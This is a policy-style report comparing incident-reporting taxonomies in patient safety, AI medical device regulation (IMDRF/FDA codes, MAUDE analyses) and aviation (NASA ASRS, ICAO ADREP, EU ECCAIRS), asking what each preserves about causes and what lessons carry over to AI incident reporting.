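### What the minimal model kept

WHO later gave three reasons for the limited use of the ICPS: many countries already had reporting systems, few people knew about the classification, and its designers had meant it for more than incident reports. According to WHO's *Minimal Information Model User Guide*, some countries were also collecting far more data than they could turn into practical lessons, while others had not started national reporting.

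In 2011 WHO therefore began work on a simpler model, the Minimal Information Model for Patient Safety, that countries could build into their computer systems. In an early comparison of reports from Belgium, Canada, Denmark and Japan, the details varied greatly with each system's purpose and resources, but the broad categories were more consistent. The table matches the ten ICPS classes with the nearest fields in the model's two versions, both of which also have space for free text.

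| ICPS class | Basic model (8 fields) | Advanced model (10 fields) |
|---|---|---|
| Incident type | Incident type | Incident type |
| Patient outcomes | Incident outcome | Incident outcome |
| Patient characteristics | Age and sex (one field) | Age and sex (one field) |
| Incident characteristics | Time; location; reporter's role | Time; location; reporter's role |
| Contributing factors | Part of "agents involved" | Causes; contributing factors |
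| Mitigating factors | Part of "agents involved" | Mitigating factors |
| Ameliorating actions and actions to reduce risk | Resulting action | Resulting actions |
| Detection | No separate field | No separate field |
| Organizational outcomes | No separate field | No separate field |

The basic version reduces the coverage of causes the most. A reporter names the "agents" involved and can mark each one as a suspected cause, a contributing factor or a mitigating factor. *A Patient Safety Information Model for Interoperability* (Rodrigues, 2016) describes related work on formally defining how the concepts connect. That work links events by the relation "PrecededBy", which means only that one came before the other, because proving that one caused the other is often impossible.

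The European validation in 2015 covered 407 reports in 25 formats from 10 countries. Seven countries complied fully with the model's categories. This is good evidence that national forms already had much in common, but not that two people would fill in the fields the same way. The review also found that the "learning" component of the reporting systems was of very limited use. Only four countries took part in a later evaluation in other regions, and they complied with the basic model. WHO still considers the categories for causation unfinished. The model is much shorter than the OECD's common framework for AI incidents, which has 29 criteria.

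### England's national database

England's National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) had plenty of reports, which were copies of records from the local systems of hospitals and other providers. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, the providers were the main users of these records, and the national collection was secondary.

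The NRLS closed in June 2024. NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems* attributes the closure to ageing infrastructure and says that the replacement, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), receives about 3 million records a year. In MEG's *Lucie Mussett*, an interview on a software vendor's website, the project lead also gives an organizational reason. An earlier agency had planned to merge the NRLS with StEIS, the separate system for serious incidents, but the plan stalled when the government dissolved the agency. Neither explanation has much to do with the NRLS's categories.

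NHS England's *Primary care information on the new national learn from patient safety events* describes four kinds of record that LFPSE accepts. Staff can report actual or possible harm, a poor outcome that may or may not involve an incident, a future risk, or good care that others could learn from. The poor outcome option is helpful because staff can use it before anyone knows the cause.

### Collecting and investigating

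Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argues that health care copied aviation's systems for collecting reports without the investigations that made the reports useful, and that "we collect too much and do too little". In the NRLS, one of the paper's examples, falls made up about a fifth of 1.7 million incidents. Macrae thinks hospitals could record common falls better in other ways and save incident reports for serious or unexpected events.

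On this view, a report needs very little detail. Knowing that a patient received a drug meant for someone else is enough to justify an investigation, and further details from the reporter may well be wrong. The causes should be established through investigation rather than through the taxonomy.

WHO mentions one large English hospital that receives 30,000 reports a year, or about 82 a day. The hospital can't examine all of them in depth, and even rough codes for type and severity would help it choose which to investigate. But WHO points out that airlines also collect large numbers of reports and still find the resources to investigate most incidents.

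A research group defended large databases in *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae. The group had analysed more than 50,000 free-text reports from primary care in England and Wales. It agreed that increasing the number of reports should not be a goal in itself, but saw an opportunity to target reporting in particular specialties. Pooling reports could well help in primary care, since a single practice may see a given mistake only once.

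The ability to recode incident reports is a better argument for keeping narratives than for national codes. *Diagnostic error in the emergency department*, a study of missed and wrong diagnoses, recoded the free text of NRLS reports under a different scheme. It put incidents and contributing factors in chronological order, so that a reader could see, for example, that a test result nobody followed up had led to a missed diagnosis. *Patient safety in prisons* used a similar scheme, based on more than 70,000 reports and aligned with the ICPS. Its coders recorded only what the reports stated, so they could not recover causes that the reporters had left out.

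Large collections of incident reports have had modest results so far. Sir Liam Donaldson, the main author of WHO's 2020 report, says they have revealed new risks and clusters of harm, but that regular, usable lessons have been much harder to get. Experts from 18 countries at a 2016 WHO meeting reported very few examples of analysis that had made patients safer.

### Why the causal part failed

The parts of the ICPS kept in the minimal model are mostly those that a reporter can fill in on the day, such as the type of incident, when and where it happened, and how it affected the patient. WHO also used the framework for patient safety codes in ICD-11, its current classification of diseases. The fields that were kept are not necessarily reliable, though. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, which used a different harm scale, reported agreement of only 0.21 on the level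 of harm, compared with 0.45 and 0.48 in earlier studies.

The causal categories had faults of their own. *Classification of substandard factors in perinatal care* describes how a Dutch group started from the ICPS to classify 284 failings in care around birth. Most of the failings fitted equally well under a specific item, such as medication, and under general medical practice. The failings had already been identified, so a lack of information was probably not the main problem. The group resolved the overlap by adopting a strict hierarchy. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* drew on full investigation reports, yet it used the ICPS only for the type of incident and coded contributing factors separately.

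Jabin (2026) argues in *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* that there is a limit to how much better categories can help. If prescribing software lets a doctor enter the same order twice, a coder could call it a medication error, a user's mistake, a workflow issue or a design problem. All four may be partly right, and separating them hides how the software and the doctor's routine combined to produce the error. This is a serious objection to schemes that allow only one cause per incident, but a less serious one to a scheme that allows several and keeps the narrative.

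Causes were easier to use when the incidents had been investigated. Mitchell, Faris and colleagues (2020), in *Using the WHO international classification of patient safety framework*, applied a modified ICPS to 500 coroners' findings on deaths after medical or surgical complications, and identified sequences of incidents and contributing factors. The difference from the transplant study may also be due to the categories, which Mitchell and Faris (2018), in *Operationalising the World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety*, had rearranged to reduce overlap. A fairer test would code the same incidents twice with the same categories, once from the first report and once after an investigation.

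Both explanations are partly right, but the lack of investigation probably harmed everyday reporting more. The Dutch and Australian researchers could reduce the overlaps by reorganizing the categories, but the Danish managers would still not have known why nobody ordered the X-ray.

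## Device problem codes applied to AI medical devices

Medical device regulators partly solve the problem of unknown causes by using codes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) that describe an event and its cause separately. Manufacturers can add the cause after they have investigated. They use the same codes for hip implants, powered wheelchairs and AI software that reads X-rays, so the codes are a direct test of how well an established sector taxonomy works for AI failures.

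### Coding a missed pneumonia

The coding guide by IMDRF (2026) includes an example in which AI software for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays failed to flag a 73-year-old patient with COPD, a chronic lung disease. Diagnosis and treatment were delayed, and the patient was admitted to intensive care. An investigation found that the training data contained too few elderly patients with other illnesses, and that the software had mistaken patterns common in COPD for normal variation. The guide assigns the case codes from all seven IMDRF annexes, A to G.

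| Annex | What the codes describe | Codes for the missed pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| A | Device problem | False negative result |
| B | Type of investigation | Event history log review; analysis of information from the user or a third party |
| C | Investigation findings | AI training/validation problem identified |
| D | Investigation conclusion | Cause traced to AI training/validation process |
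| E | Clinical signs, symptoms or conditions | Pneumonia |
| F | Health impact | Misdiagnosis; delay to diagnosis; delay to treatment; disease progression; exacerbation of existing condition |
| G | Component | Computer software |

Device problem codes describe what somebody observed, without guesses about the cause. If an infusion pump sounds an alarm because it is empty, coders should not record the alarm as a malfunction, since the alarm worked. Coders record the cause later. In another of the guide's examples, doctors remove an implant because its battery ran down too early. The first report has codes for the battery and its premature discharge, and the final report has codes for a faulty capacitor, which had increased the current. Analysts can then look for trends in capacitors as well as batteries.

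Every report should have at least one code from each group, even when nobody knows what happened, so the terminology includes codes for "insufficient information" and for investigations that are still under way. These codes are useful because they let the regulator distinguish unavailable information from a forgotten field. But they also let a manufacturer that knows only the name of the device submit a fully coded report, so a high completion rate is poor evidence that anyone understood the event.

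Oracle's *IMDRF/FDA codes updates* dates the two AI codes, in annexes C and D, to March 2022. Both are very broad. The FDA's definition of the conclusion code, in CISMeF's *Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process*, covers problems with either the process or the data used to train or validate a model. A coder would have to choose the same code for mislabeled X-rays, a badly designed validation test and data with too few elderly patients.

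The guide recommends that organizations check the quality of their own coding, but it gives no figures on how often coders agree. One of its examples suggests that coding is difficult even for the working group. In that example, a powered wheelchair apparently moved by itself, and its user fell and needed stitches. The guide lists a conclusion code, "cause not established", under investigation findings, where it doesn't belong. It also leaves out the wheelchair's overdue brake maintenance, on the ground that it was not directly related to the root cause, although the investigation never established one. If other wheelchairs with overdue maintenance also moved by themselves, nobody could find the pattern from the codes.

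### The same case under an AI failure category

An AI incident database might instead classify the missed pneumonia by the kind of AI failure. One suitable category is covariate shift. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a change in the distribution of a population's characteristics. It can occur when the training data did not represent the patients doctors later use the model on. The table compares this category with the device codes.

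| Fact about the case | Device codes | "Covariate shift" |
|---|---|---|
| The software missed a disease | Recorded | Lost |
| Treatment was late and the patient got worse | Recorded | Lost |
| The cause lay in training or validation | Recorded | Implied at most |
| The patient was unlike most of the training data | Lost | Recorded |
| The training data had too few elderly patients with other illnesses | Lost | Lost |
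| The problem appeared only in version 2.3 | Lost | Lost |

The AI category "covariate shift" would be more useful for comparing sectors. A bank whose credit model misjudges applicants who differ from its past customers could use the same category, and both the bank and the hospital might learn to compare the training data with the people they serve. But a hospital that saw only "covariate shift" would not know that its software was missing pneumonia. The device code "false negative result" identifies the missed diagnosis but not its cause, since it also covers laboratory tests that failed for chemical reasons.

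Coders might also disagree about the AI category, since two labels would be correct. One coder could reasonably choose "biased performance" because the software did worse for older patients.

The missing version number is probably the most serious gap in both records. The problem appeared after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions, so hospitals might have been able to return to the earlier version while they waited for a correction. The codes also omit the stay in intensive care, even though five of them cover health impact. Only the narrative contains all of these facts.

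IMDRF allows manufacturers to create more specific codes for internal use if each is a subdivision of an existing code, much like a common core with extensions. A company could put "elderly patients underrepresented" below the code for training problems without changing the regulators' totals. However, *IMDRF Updates Terminologies for Categorized Adverse Event Reporting* (Boldrick and Pugh, 2025) explains that companies report the IMDRF code and keep the more specific one to themselves. Competitors with the same gap in their training data would therefore learn nothing from the more specific code.

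### How reports reach the FDA

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events to the FDA. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five days if they must act quickly to prevent a substantial public health risk. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), where the main event types are malfunction, injury and death.

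Reporters can use the FDA's own codes or IMDRF's, because each FDA code corresponds to exactly one IMDRF code. According to FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes*, the agency no longer adds codes at manufacturers' request and refers manufacturers to IMDRF instead. A new submission portal replaced the old web interface in April 2025 but did not change how reporters classify their reports.

A crosswalk works well here because the agencies made the two lists match. A newer crosswalk, to MedDRA, is coarser. IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026) announces a mapping for the top two levels of device problem codes. "False negative result" and "false positive result" are on the third level, below "incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result". Anyone who translates them through this parent code can no longer tell a missed disease from a false alarm.

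### What the MAUDE reports contain

*From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in health care, cites an analysis of 266 reports on 25 machine-learning devices, dated January 2015 to October 2021. Of these reports, 16% described harm and 4% described near misses. Two investigators classified each narrative independently and settled their disagreements. They used an existing scheme for health information technology and added categories for algorithm errors, mistakes in operating a device, and use of a device for an unintended purpose.

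Problems with acquiring data contributed to 82% of the events. In most of these, faults such as overheating or unexpected movement prevented the equipment from capturing any data. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, so the overall percentages reflect that machine more than AI. Algorithm errors were the main contributor in only 25 reports.

Problems with use were rare but more often harmful than device problems. Ten of the 18 reports on use described harm (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 on device problems (13%). Five of the 18 involved a home heart monitor that displayed "normal sinus rhythm" while its owner was having a heart attack. The monitor could detect some irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and the manufacturer blamed the users. At least one person delayed going to hospital because of the reading. A heart can have a normal rhythm during a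 heart attack, so the reading may have been correct, and a taxonomy that covered only model failures would have no suitable code for this problem.

Babic and colleagues studied a larger set of 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, which they linked to a dataset of 823 AI devices cleared by the FDA. About 91% of the reports were of malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, accounted for 594 reports (63%). The four most common product codes accounted for 82%. The paper also states that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of events, but this is impossible given the figures in its own table. The reports are still so concentrated that a pooled total for "AI devices" is a poor guide to most of them. The two manufacturers with the most reports may also be more conscientious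 about reporting.

Both death reports were about the glucose monitor. In one case, a relative told the company that the death was unrelated to the device. In the other, the relative mentioned many health problems, and nothing linked the death to the device. The FDA reserves the "death" event type for deaths that the reporter thinks the device caused or may have caused, so the correct count was probably zero.

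Babic and colleagues also object to an "injury" report about software that analyses blood flow in the heart. The patient had received a false negative result, but the company traced it to a human analyst's mistake. This objection is weaker because, by their own account, the rules can make an event reportable even when the cause is user error. "Injury" is also an outcome code, so it misleads only if someone reads it as a cause code. The annex D codes exist to prevent that misreading, although the paper's analysis concentrates on the three event types.

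Many reports also lacked basic facts. The table shows how often three fields on the form were empty or contained "no information".

| Field | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Event location | 100% | 90.1% |
| Event date | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The location field was nearly useless for ordinary devices too, so AI is not the main reason it failed. But the missing information may matter more for AI, because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients. A new failure code would not supply this information, because manufacturers often tried to get more details and failed. One glucose monitor user, for example, refused to help the company troubleshoot.

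Even a complete report may not show whether AI was involved. TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. By then, according to the Reuters report *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. To judge whether the change made the device more dangerous, an analyst would need the software version for each report and the number of operations before and after the change, neither of which the component code "computer software" provides.

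*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices and found that those with information missing from their supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Use-related deviations were the most common trigger for recalls. This seems to conflict with the 266 reports, of which only 7% involved use problems, but the mammography machine dominated that collection and the two studies may define use problems differently. Together they are a fairly good reason to keep codes for use alongside any codes for the model.

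### Failures without an event

Some AI failures can't be seen in a report about a single patient. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a model predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. The model may still be working correctly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same prediction to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong.

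Differences between groups of patients are just as hard to see. Suppose hospitals use an X-ray model on 1,000 people with pneumonia, 100 of whom also have COPD. The model misses the pneumonia in 30% of the patients with COPD and 10% of the others.

| Group | Patients with pneumonia | Missed by the model | Reports if hospitals report one miss in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| With COPD | 100 | 30 | 3 |
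| Without COPD | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 12 |

Three-quarters of the reports concern patients without COPD, although the model is three times as likely to miss a patient with COPD. An analyst can detect this difference in miss rates only by knowing how many patients of each kind the model examined, which MAUDE does not record. A code for biased performance would not help at this stage, because no hospital would have a reason to choose it for any of the 12 patients.

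Babic and colleagues point out that users also cannot report concept drift to MAUDE, because it is not an adverse event. Concept drift is a change over time in the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct answers. They suggest that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use. They also suggest that manufacturers check whether similar patients get similar results.

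*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers whether British hospitals could let AI clear X-rays without a radiologist. It suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software has classified as normal, which would measure the miss rate directly. But the sample would have to be large enough to include rare groups, and the extra reading would use up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

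Regulators often lack a baseline for such comparisons. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that manufacturers had reported no bias assessment for 631 devices, 91.3% of those examined. If nobody measured how a model performed on elderly patients before its release, later monitoring can show that the model performs badly on them but not whether its performance has declined.

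### Missing codes and missing reports

Better codes would close only some of these gaps. A missing code is a problem when someone reports a failure and cannot classify it. IMDRF has a code for this situation, "appropriate term/code not available". Counting how often it appears in reports on AI devices would help show how common the problem is, but neither of the two MAUDE studies gives that count. The evidence for missing codes comes mainly from comparing known AI failures with the available categories, which shows that the categories are too broad but not how many reports they have distorted.

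Under-reporting is a separate problem, because events may go unreported even when the right code exists. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists several reasons, including that people don't connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work somewhere with a culture of not reporting. The first reason seems especially likely with AI. A doctor who overlooks a pneumonia that the software also failed to flag may consider the error an ordinary missed diagnosis. Babic and colleagues add that doctors may ignore a tool they find useless without reporting the problem.

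It is unclear how much goes unreported. The benefit-risk study found 489 adverse events, all from 36 devices (5.2% of those studied). The other devices may have caused harm that nobody reported, but some may be safe or little used.

The studies best support two criticisms, that many reports lack basic information and that the definition of a reportable event excludes failures visible only across many patients. Neither is a fault of the codes. A narrower criticism applies to the codes themselves, which have had a place for training problems since 2022 but don't distinguish an unrepresentative dataset from other training problems.

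IMDRF could add that distinction, but its 2026 release added no codes for device problems or investigation conclusions (IMDRF, 2026). Its working group received 380 change requests for that release, up from 140 the year before, and accepted 128. The release notes list 28 new codes for clinical signs and conditions and two for findings, both of which are subdivisions of "no device problem found".

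The timetable is also slow for software. Requests close on 1 September and the accepted changes come out the following March, so someone who notices a gap just after the deadline has to wait about 18 months. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had already received software updates. A device could go through several versions before a code for a new kind of failure appeared.

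## Aviation's confidential reports and its standard occurrence codes

Aviation has two kinds of reporting scheme. American pilots, controllers and other staff can send NASA a confidential account of something that went wrong, often through their own mistake, and experts read it. Airlines and authorities around the world file official reports with standard codes, so that countries can combine the reports.

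The confidential scheme began after TWA Flight 514, bound for Dulles Airport near Washington, hit a mountaintop on 1 December 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. Sharing that one account with TWA might have prevented the crash, even without a taxonomy.

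The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, asked NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) because NASA does not investigate or punish pilots. The system opened in April 1976 and accepts reports of incidents, near misses and hazardous situations, but not of accidents or crimes. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that incident reports are attractive because incidents are much more common than accidents, and because the crews survive and will usually talk if someone promises to protect them.

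### How a report becomes a record

The FAA can still find that a reporter broke the rules, but it waives the fine or licence suspension under certain conditions. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* quotes the four conditions from the FAA's policy: the violation was inadvertent; it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence; the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years; and the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they learned or should have learned of it.

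A strip at the top of the form has the reporter's name and address. Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen each report within five working days. They give it a broad category, decide whether anyone needs an urgent warning, and combine reports of the same event into one record. Only some reports then get detailed analysis, during which an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA calls this a callback.

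NASA then returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and removes identifying details from the record. Analysts assign the codes, and after a final check for coding errors, the record goes into a public database. NASA destroys the original report. This protects the reporter very well, but nobody can go back later with another question.

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports in total and now generally receives over 10,000 a month, although it received only 8,846 in February 2026. Most no longer come directly from individuals. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, a document on the paperwork involved, NASA expects 126,000 aviation reports a year, with airlines forwarding 107,100 of them (85%) from their own reporting systems. The airlines use their own forms and send only selected fields, so the consistency of the codes depends more on NASA's analysts than on a common form.

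About one report in 280 has led to an alert. In 2023, for example, NASA warned that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and promised corrected charts by 5 October. A reader who knew what a holding pattern was could recognize this hazard without codes.

### What the codes record and omit

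The codes cover outcomes and causes, and a record can have several of each. The examples in this table come from NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System Database Fields*.

| Code group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | What went wrong | Near mid-air collision; runway incursion; altitude deviation |
| Detector | Who or what noticed | Flight crew; air traffic control; terrain warning |
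| Result | What happened next | Evasive action; rejected takeoff; aircraft damaged |
| Human factors | What affected the people involved | Fatigue; distraction; communication breakdown |
| Contributing factors | Conditions that played a part | Weather; staffing; manuals; chart or publication |
| Primary problem | The main contributing factor | The same 16 options, plus "ambiguous" |

Two drone flights in October 2025 show how much these codes leave out. Both are in NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a set of 50 records. In the first, a search and rescue team demonstrated its drone at a conference. Back home, the pilot reread the team's authorization and realised it covered only flights within the team's own county.

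In the second case, a hobbyist flew a drone from a balcony over a restricted area. The hobbyist had tried to check the airspace in the B4UFly app, but the app no longer worked and its link to the FAA's website produced an error. The hobbyist then relied on an aviation chart, which did not mark the restricted area. Three police officers arrived later that day.

| Code group | Search and rescue team | Hobbyist |
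|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Airspace violation; three procedural deviations | The same four codes |
| Detector | Drone crew | Other person |
| Result | None reported | Police or security involved |
| Human factors | Situational awareness | Situational awareness; human-machine interface |
| Contributing factors | Chart or publication; human factors | The same two, plus procedure |
| Primary problem | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |

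The team needed to read its authorization before travelling, while the FAA could have helped the hobbyist by repairing a link. The codes for the two reports don't show this, because they differ mainly in who noticed the problem and whether the police came. Two other reports in the set also involve airspace apps. In one, the app showed a higher altitude limit than the pilot's authorization allowed, and in the other, the pilot made a mistake while using an app. Someone studying these apps would do better to search the narratives than the codes.

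NASA's *ASRS Database Online* describes the codes only as a means of retrieving and analysing records, and recommends the narratives for research, training and policy. ASRS preserves causes fairly well by the third test in the first section, because readers can always go from the code to a narrative.

The code list has also expanded to cover new technology. The version that archivists saved in 2020 had nothing specific to drones. The 2026 records include the drone's weight class, how the pilot controlled it, and how many drones the pilot was flying at once. These additions are much like a sector extension.

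### What the reports cannot show

NASA warns recipients of ASRS data that the reports are not a random sample, because people choose whether to report. ASRS receives several thousand reports of altitude deviations a year, but NASA does not know whether these are more than half of all altitude deviations or only a small fraction. If one area has more reports of near mid-air collisions than another, its pilots may simply be more aware of ASRS. The FAA advises that the data generally should not be used to determine distributions or trends.

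Yearly report totals do not measure how safe flying is. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, as the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The reports in the public database are also selected a second time, because analysts choose which ones to code in full.

NASA thinks the counts set a minimum, so 881 reports of a type of event mean at least 881 such events. This is true only if analysts have merged all the duplicates and the reporters were right about what they saw. NASA does not investigate the accounts. In 6 of the 50 drone records, it is unclear from the summary whether the object was a drone, and one pilot thought it might have been a kite. The FAA notes that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, as flight recorders later show.

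### Standard codes for official reports

Official reports have a different problem, which is that their sources describe the same thing in different ways. *The role of Taxonomies*, by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), explains that the agency receives data from many such sources, and that analysts can't learn much from the combined data unless the definitions match. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, led the development of a common taxonomy called ADREP (Accident/Incident Data Reporting).

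ADREP is a collection of attributes, each with a list of permitted values. ICAO's *ADREP Taxonomy* includes attributes for aircraft type, damage, injury level, events and the phase of flight in which they happened. Like the IMDRF codes for medical devices, it lists what happened (descriptive factors) separately from why (explanatory factors).

An event's occurrence category is its broadest description. The categories include loss of control in flight and failure of a component other than the engine. A joint team from ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an American partnership of government and industry, writes the common definitions for these categories.

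In 2011 the team extended the categories for loss of control in flight and component failure to drones. If a drone strays from its path because it has lost its datalink, coders choose loss of control in flight. If a component failure directly caused the lost link, they choose component failure instead, according to ICAO's revision notes. The team avoided creating a new category, but anyone counting lost links has to search both categories, and coders have to know what caused the lost link before they can choose between them.

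Europe applies ADREP through the ECCAIRS software (European Coordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems). EASA now manages both the software and the detailed taxonomy, and in 2020 it released a rebuilt version of the software, ECCAIRS 2.

A 2003 European Union directive required every member state to collect reports, but they still took different approaches and used several databases. Some also held back data for fear that others would use it to compare their safety records. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) replaced the directive. It argues that countries identify safety problems more efficiently when they exchange information in a network than when they work alone, and it requires databases to be compatible with ECCAIRS and ADREP.

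The regulation covers "occurrences", meaning safety-related events that endanger people or aircraft, or could do so if left uncorrected. These include accidents and near misses. Staff have 72 hours to report an occurrence to their organization, which has another 72 hours to inform the authority. National authorities must send each report to a European Central Repository within 30 days of entering it in their own database. Countries are not supposed to use the shared reports to assign blame or rank each other.

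The regulation's structure is close to a common core with extensions. Every report has the same basic fields, and some kinds of occurrence need additional ones. EASA's *ECCAIRS Coding Guidance* (2022) lists the basic fields, which include the date, the place, the occurrence category, the narrative and the language of the narrative. Requirements vary even within this one industry, as less complex aircraft have a simplified list of reportable occurrences because their hazards differ from those of airliners.

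### Whether the coding is any good

The repository grew from 1.1 million reports at the end of 2014 to 2.5 million in 2019. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) estimates that the regulation made reports about 10% more complete. This figure measures how often the mandatory fields are filled in, so it doesn't show whether the coders chose the right values. Some reporters complained that certain fields were irrelevant to them. EASA replied that all the common fields were relevant but had to be filled in only where they applied.

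The growth is hard to interpret because most member states do not separate mandatory from voluntary reports in their databases, so analysts can't easily tell how many reports in the repository are voluntary. An extra field marking each report as mandatory or voluntary would fix this.

Standard coding also takes time. Staff do most of the quality checks by hand, and national authorities told the European Commission that collecting and processing reports left them little time to analyse them. Sometimes a country uploads a report that concerns another country but doesn't notify that country, which then never learns of the hazard. Something similar happened before the TWA crash, although the reports are now in a shared database with compatible codes.

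Evidence on whether coders agree is weaker for aviation than for MedDRA or the WHO classification. NASA checks its analysts' coding before publication, but neither its briefing nor the European evaluation gives a rate of agreement, such as a kappa, and aviation's reputation can't substitute for one.

Software may make the coding more uniform. Hinson and colleagues used voluntary safety reports that experts had labelled by hand to train a model to assign human factors codes to new reports. Such a model could save a lot of work, but it will learn any labelling habits the experts share, and it can only find factors that already have a code.

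Other researchers search the narratives for information the codes were not designed to capture. NASA slides from 2025, *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describe using language models to find resilient behaviour, including what people learned from an event to prepare for the next one. The hobbyist, for example, resolved never to launch without first opening an approved airspace app, and to compare its maps with other sources. ASRS's result codes can record an evasive manoeuvre but not this kind of change in habit.

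The slides propose applying the technique to the remaining types of anomaly and to other fields' safety reports. If it works there, analysts could compare some lessons across industries without first agreeing on codes. But a model can only find what reporters wrote down, so it can't identify fatigue that a reporter never mentions.

### Hospitals and railways

Other countries have copied ASRS for aviation, from Britain in 1982 to South Africa in 2013. Adapting it to another industry took more work. In 2000 NASA and the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national network of hospitals, agreed to create the Patient Safety Reporting System. Hospital staff could send confidential reports to NASA, outside their own chain of command. The new system kept ASRS's confidentiality, independence and reliance on narrative.

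Only some of the ASRS codes would work in a hospital. Hospitals don't have altitude deviations or runway incursions, so they would need a new set of anomalies. About half of the 16 contributing factors, such as staffing, manuals and procedures, would make sense in a ward. The human factors codes would transfer best, since nurses also get tired and distracted, but even these would need some rewriting. For example, when ASRS analysts record a communication breakdown, they also record who was talking to whom, and the options include flight crew, dispatchers and air traffic control. Other sectors have more often adopted HFACS, a separate scheme for human error.

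The general codes, which transfer most easily between sectors, may also be the hardest to apply consistently. The Danish managers who tested the WHO classification agreed far better on falls than on communication. NASA's analysts may well do better, because they have much more training than those managers had and can telephone the reporter. Still, a designer of a scheme for every sector would be tempted to build it from these general codes.

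NASA no longer seems to run the hospital system, since its 2025 list of forms covers aviation and railways but not hospitals. According to NASA's anniversary newsletter, American health care, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity have developed similar reporting systems. This shows that the idea appealed to people in those fields, but not that it made patients or firefighters safer.

NASA still runs the railway version, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), for the Federal Railroad Administration and expects about 4,000 reports a year. NASA calls the aviation and railway forms nearly identical, and both take about half an hour to fill in. C3RS has separate forms for transportation, mechanical and engineering staff, just as ASRS has separate forms for controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

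The legal protection had to change along with the vocabulary. ASRS relies on a nationwide FAA policy. C3RS relies on agreements between the railroad regulator and individual railway companies, so a worker's protection depends on whether the employer takes part. The same issue would arise in AI, because an engineer who reports a dangerous model may worry more about losing a job than about a fine.

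Small reporting systems cost more per report. NASA puts the contract cost at about $3 million a year for each program, or roughly $24 per aviation report and $750 per railway report. This difference is a reason for sectors with few AI incidents to share one office, although they could share its staff and computers without sharing a taxonomy.

### Why aviation learns from its reports

Macrae's explanation, described in the section on the WHO classification, is that aviation investigates what it collects. The TWA case supports this, since it was the accident investigation that uncovered the earlier near miss. The European regulation also requires organizations to analyse their occurrences, with preliminary results due within 30 days and final results within three months. The European Commission found that organizations with less mature reporting and analysis systems identify fewer hazards and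 take fewer preventive or corrective actions.

ASRS complicates this explanation because it does not investigate reports, but NASA credits it with contributing to several changes. One is the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary activity during critical phases of flight. NASA is assessing its own program, and it admits that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. But the alerts show that an expert can find a hazard just by reading reports, though somebody else needs the authority to fix it.

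Pilots from different airlines can use each other's warnings immediately because they work in a shared setting, where an approach chart means the same thing to all of them. A hospital and a bank that use the same language model have much less in common. Someone who sees at once why a summary is dangerous for a patient may not know whether a similar summary matters to a lender.

The case for standard codes is strongest in Europe, where 31 countries contribute to the repository. An analyst in Lisbon who cannot read a Finnish narrative can still search by occurrence category. Machine translation has weakened this argument since 2014, and the number of reports does not by itself make codes necessary. European countries sent 291,458 reports to the repository in 2019, while ASRS had two analysts screen each of its 107,879 reports. Reading every European report would therefore take a lot of analysts'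 time, but it would not be unreasonable.

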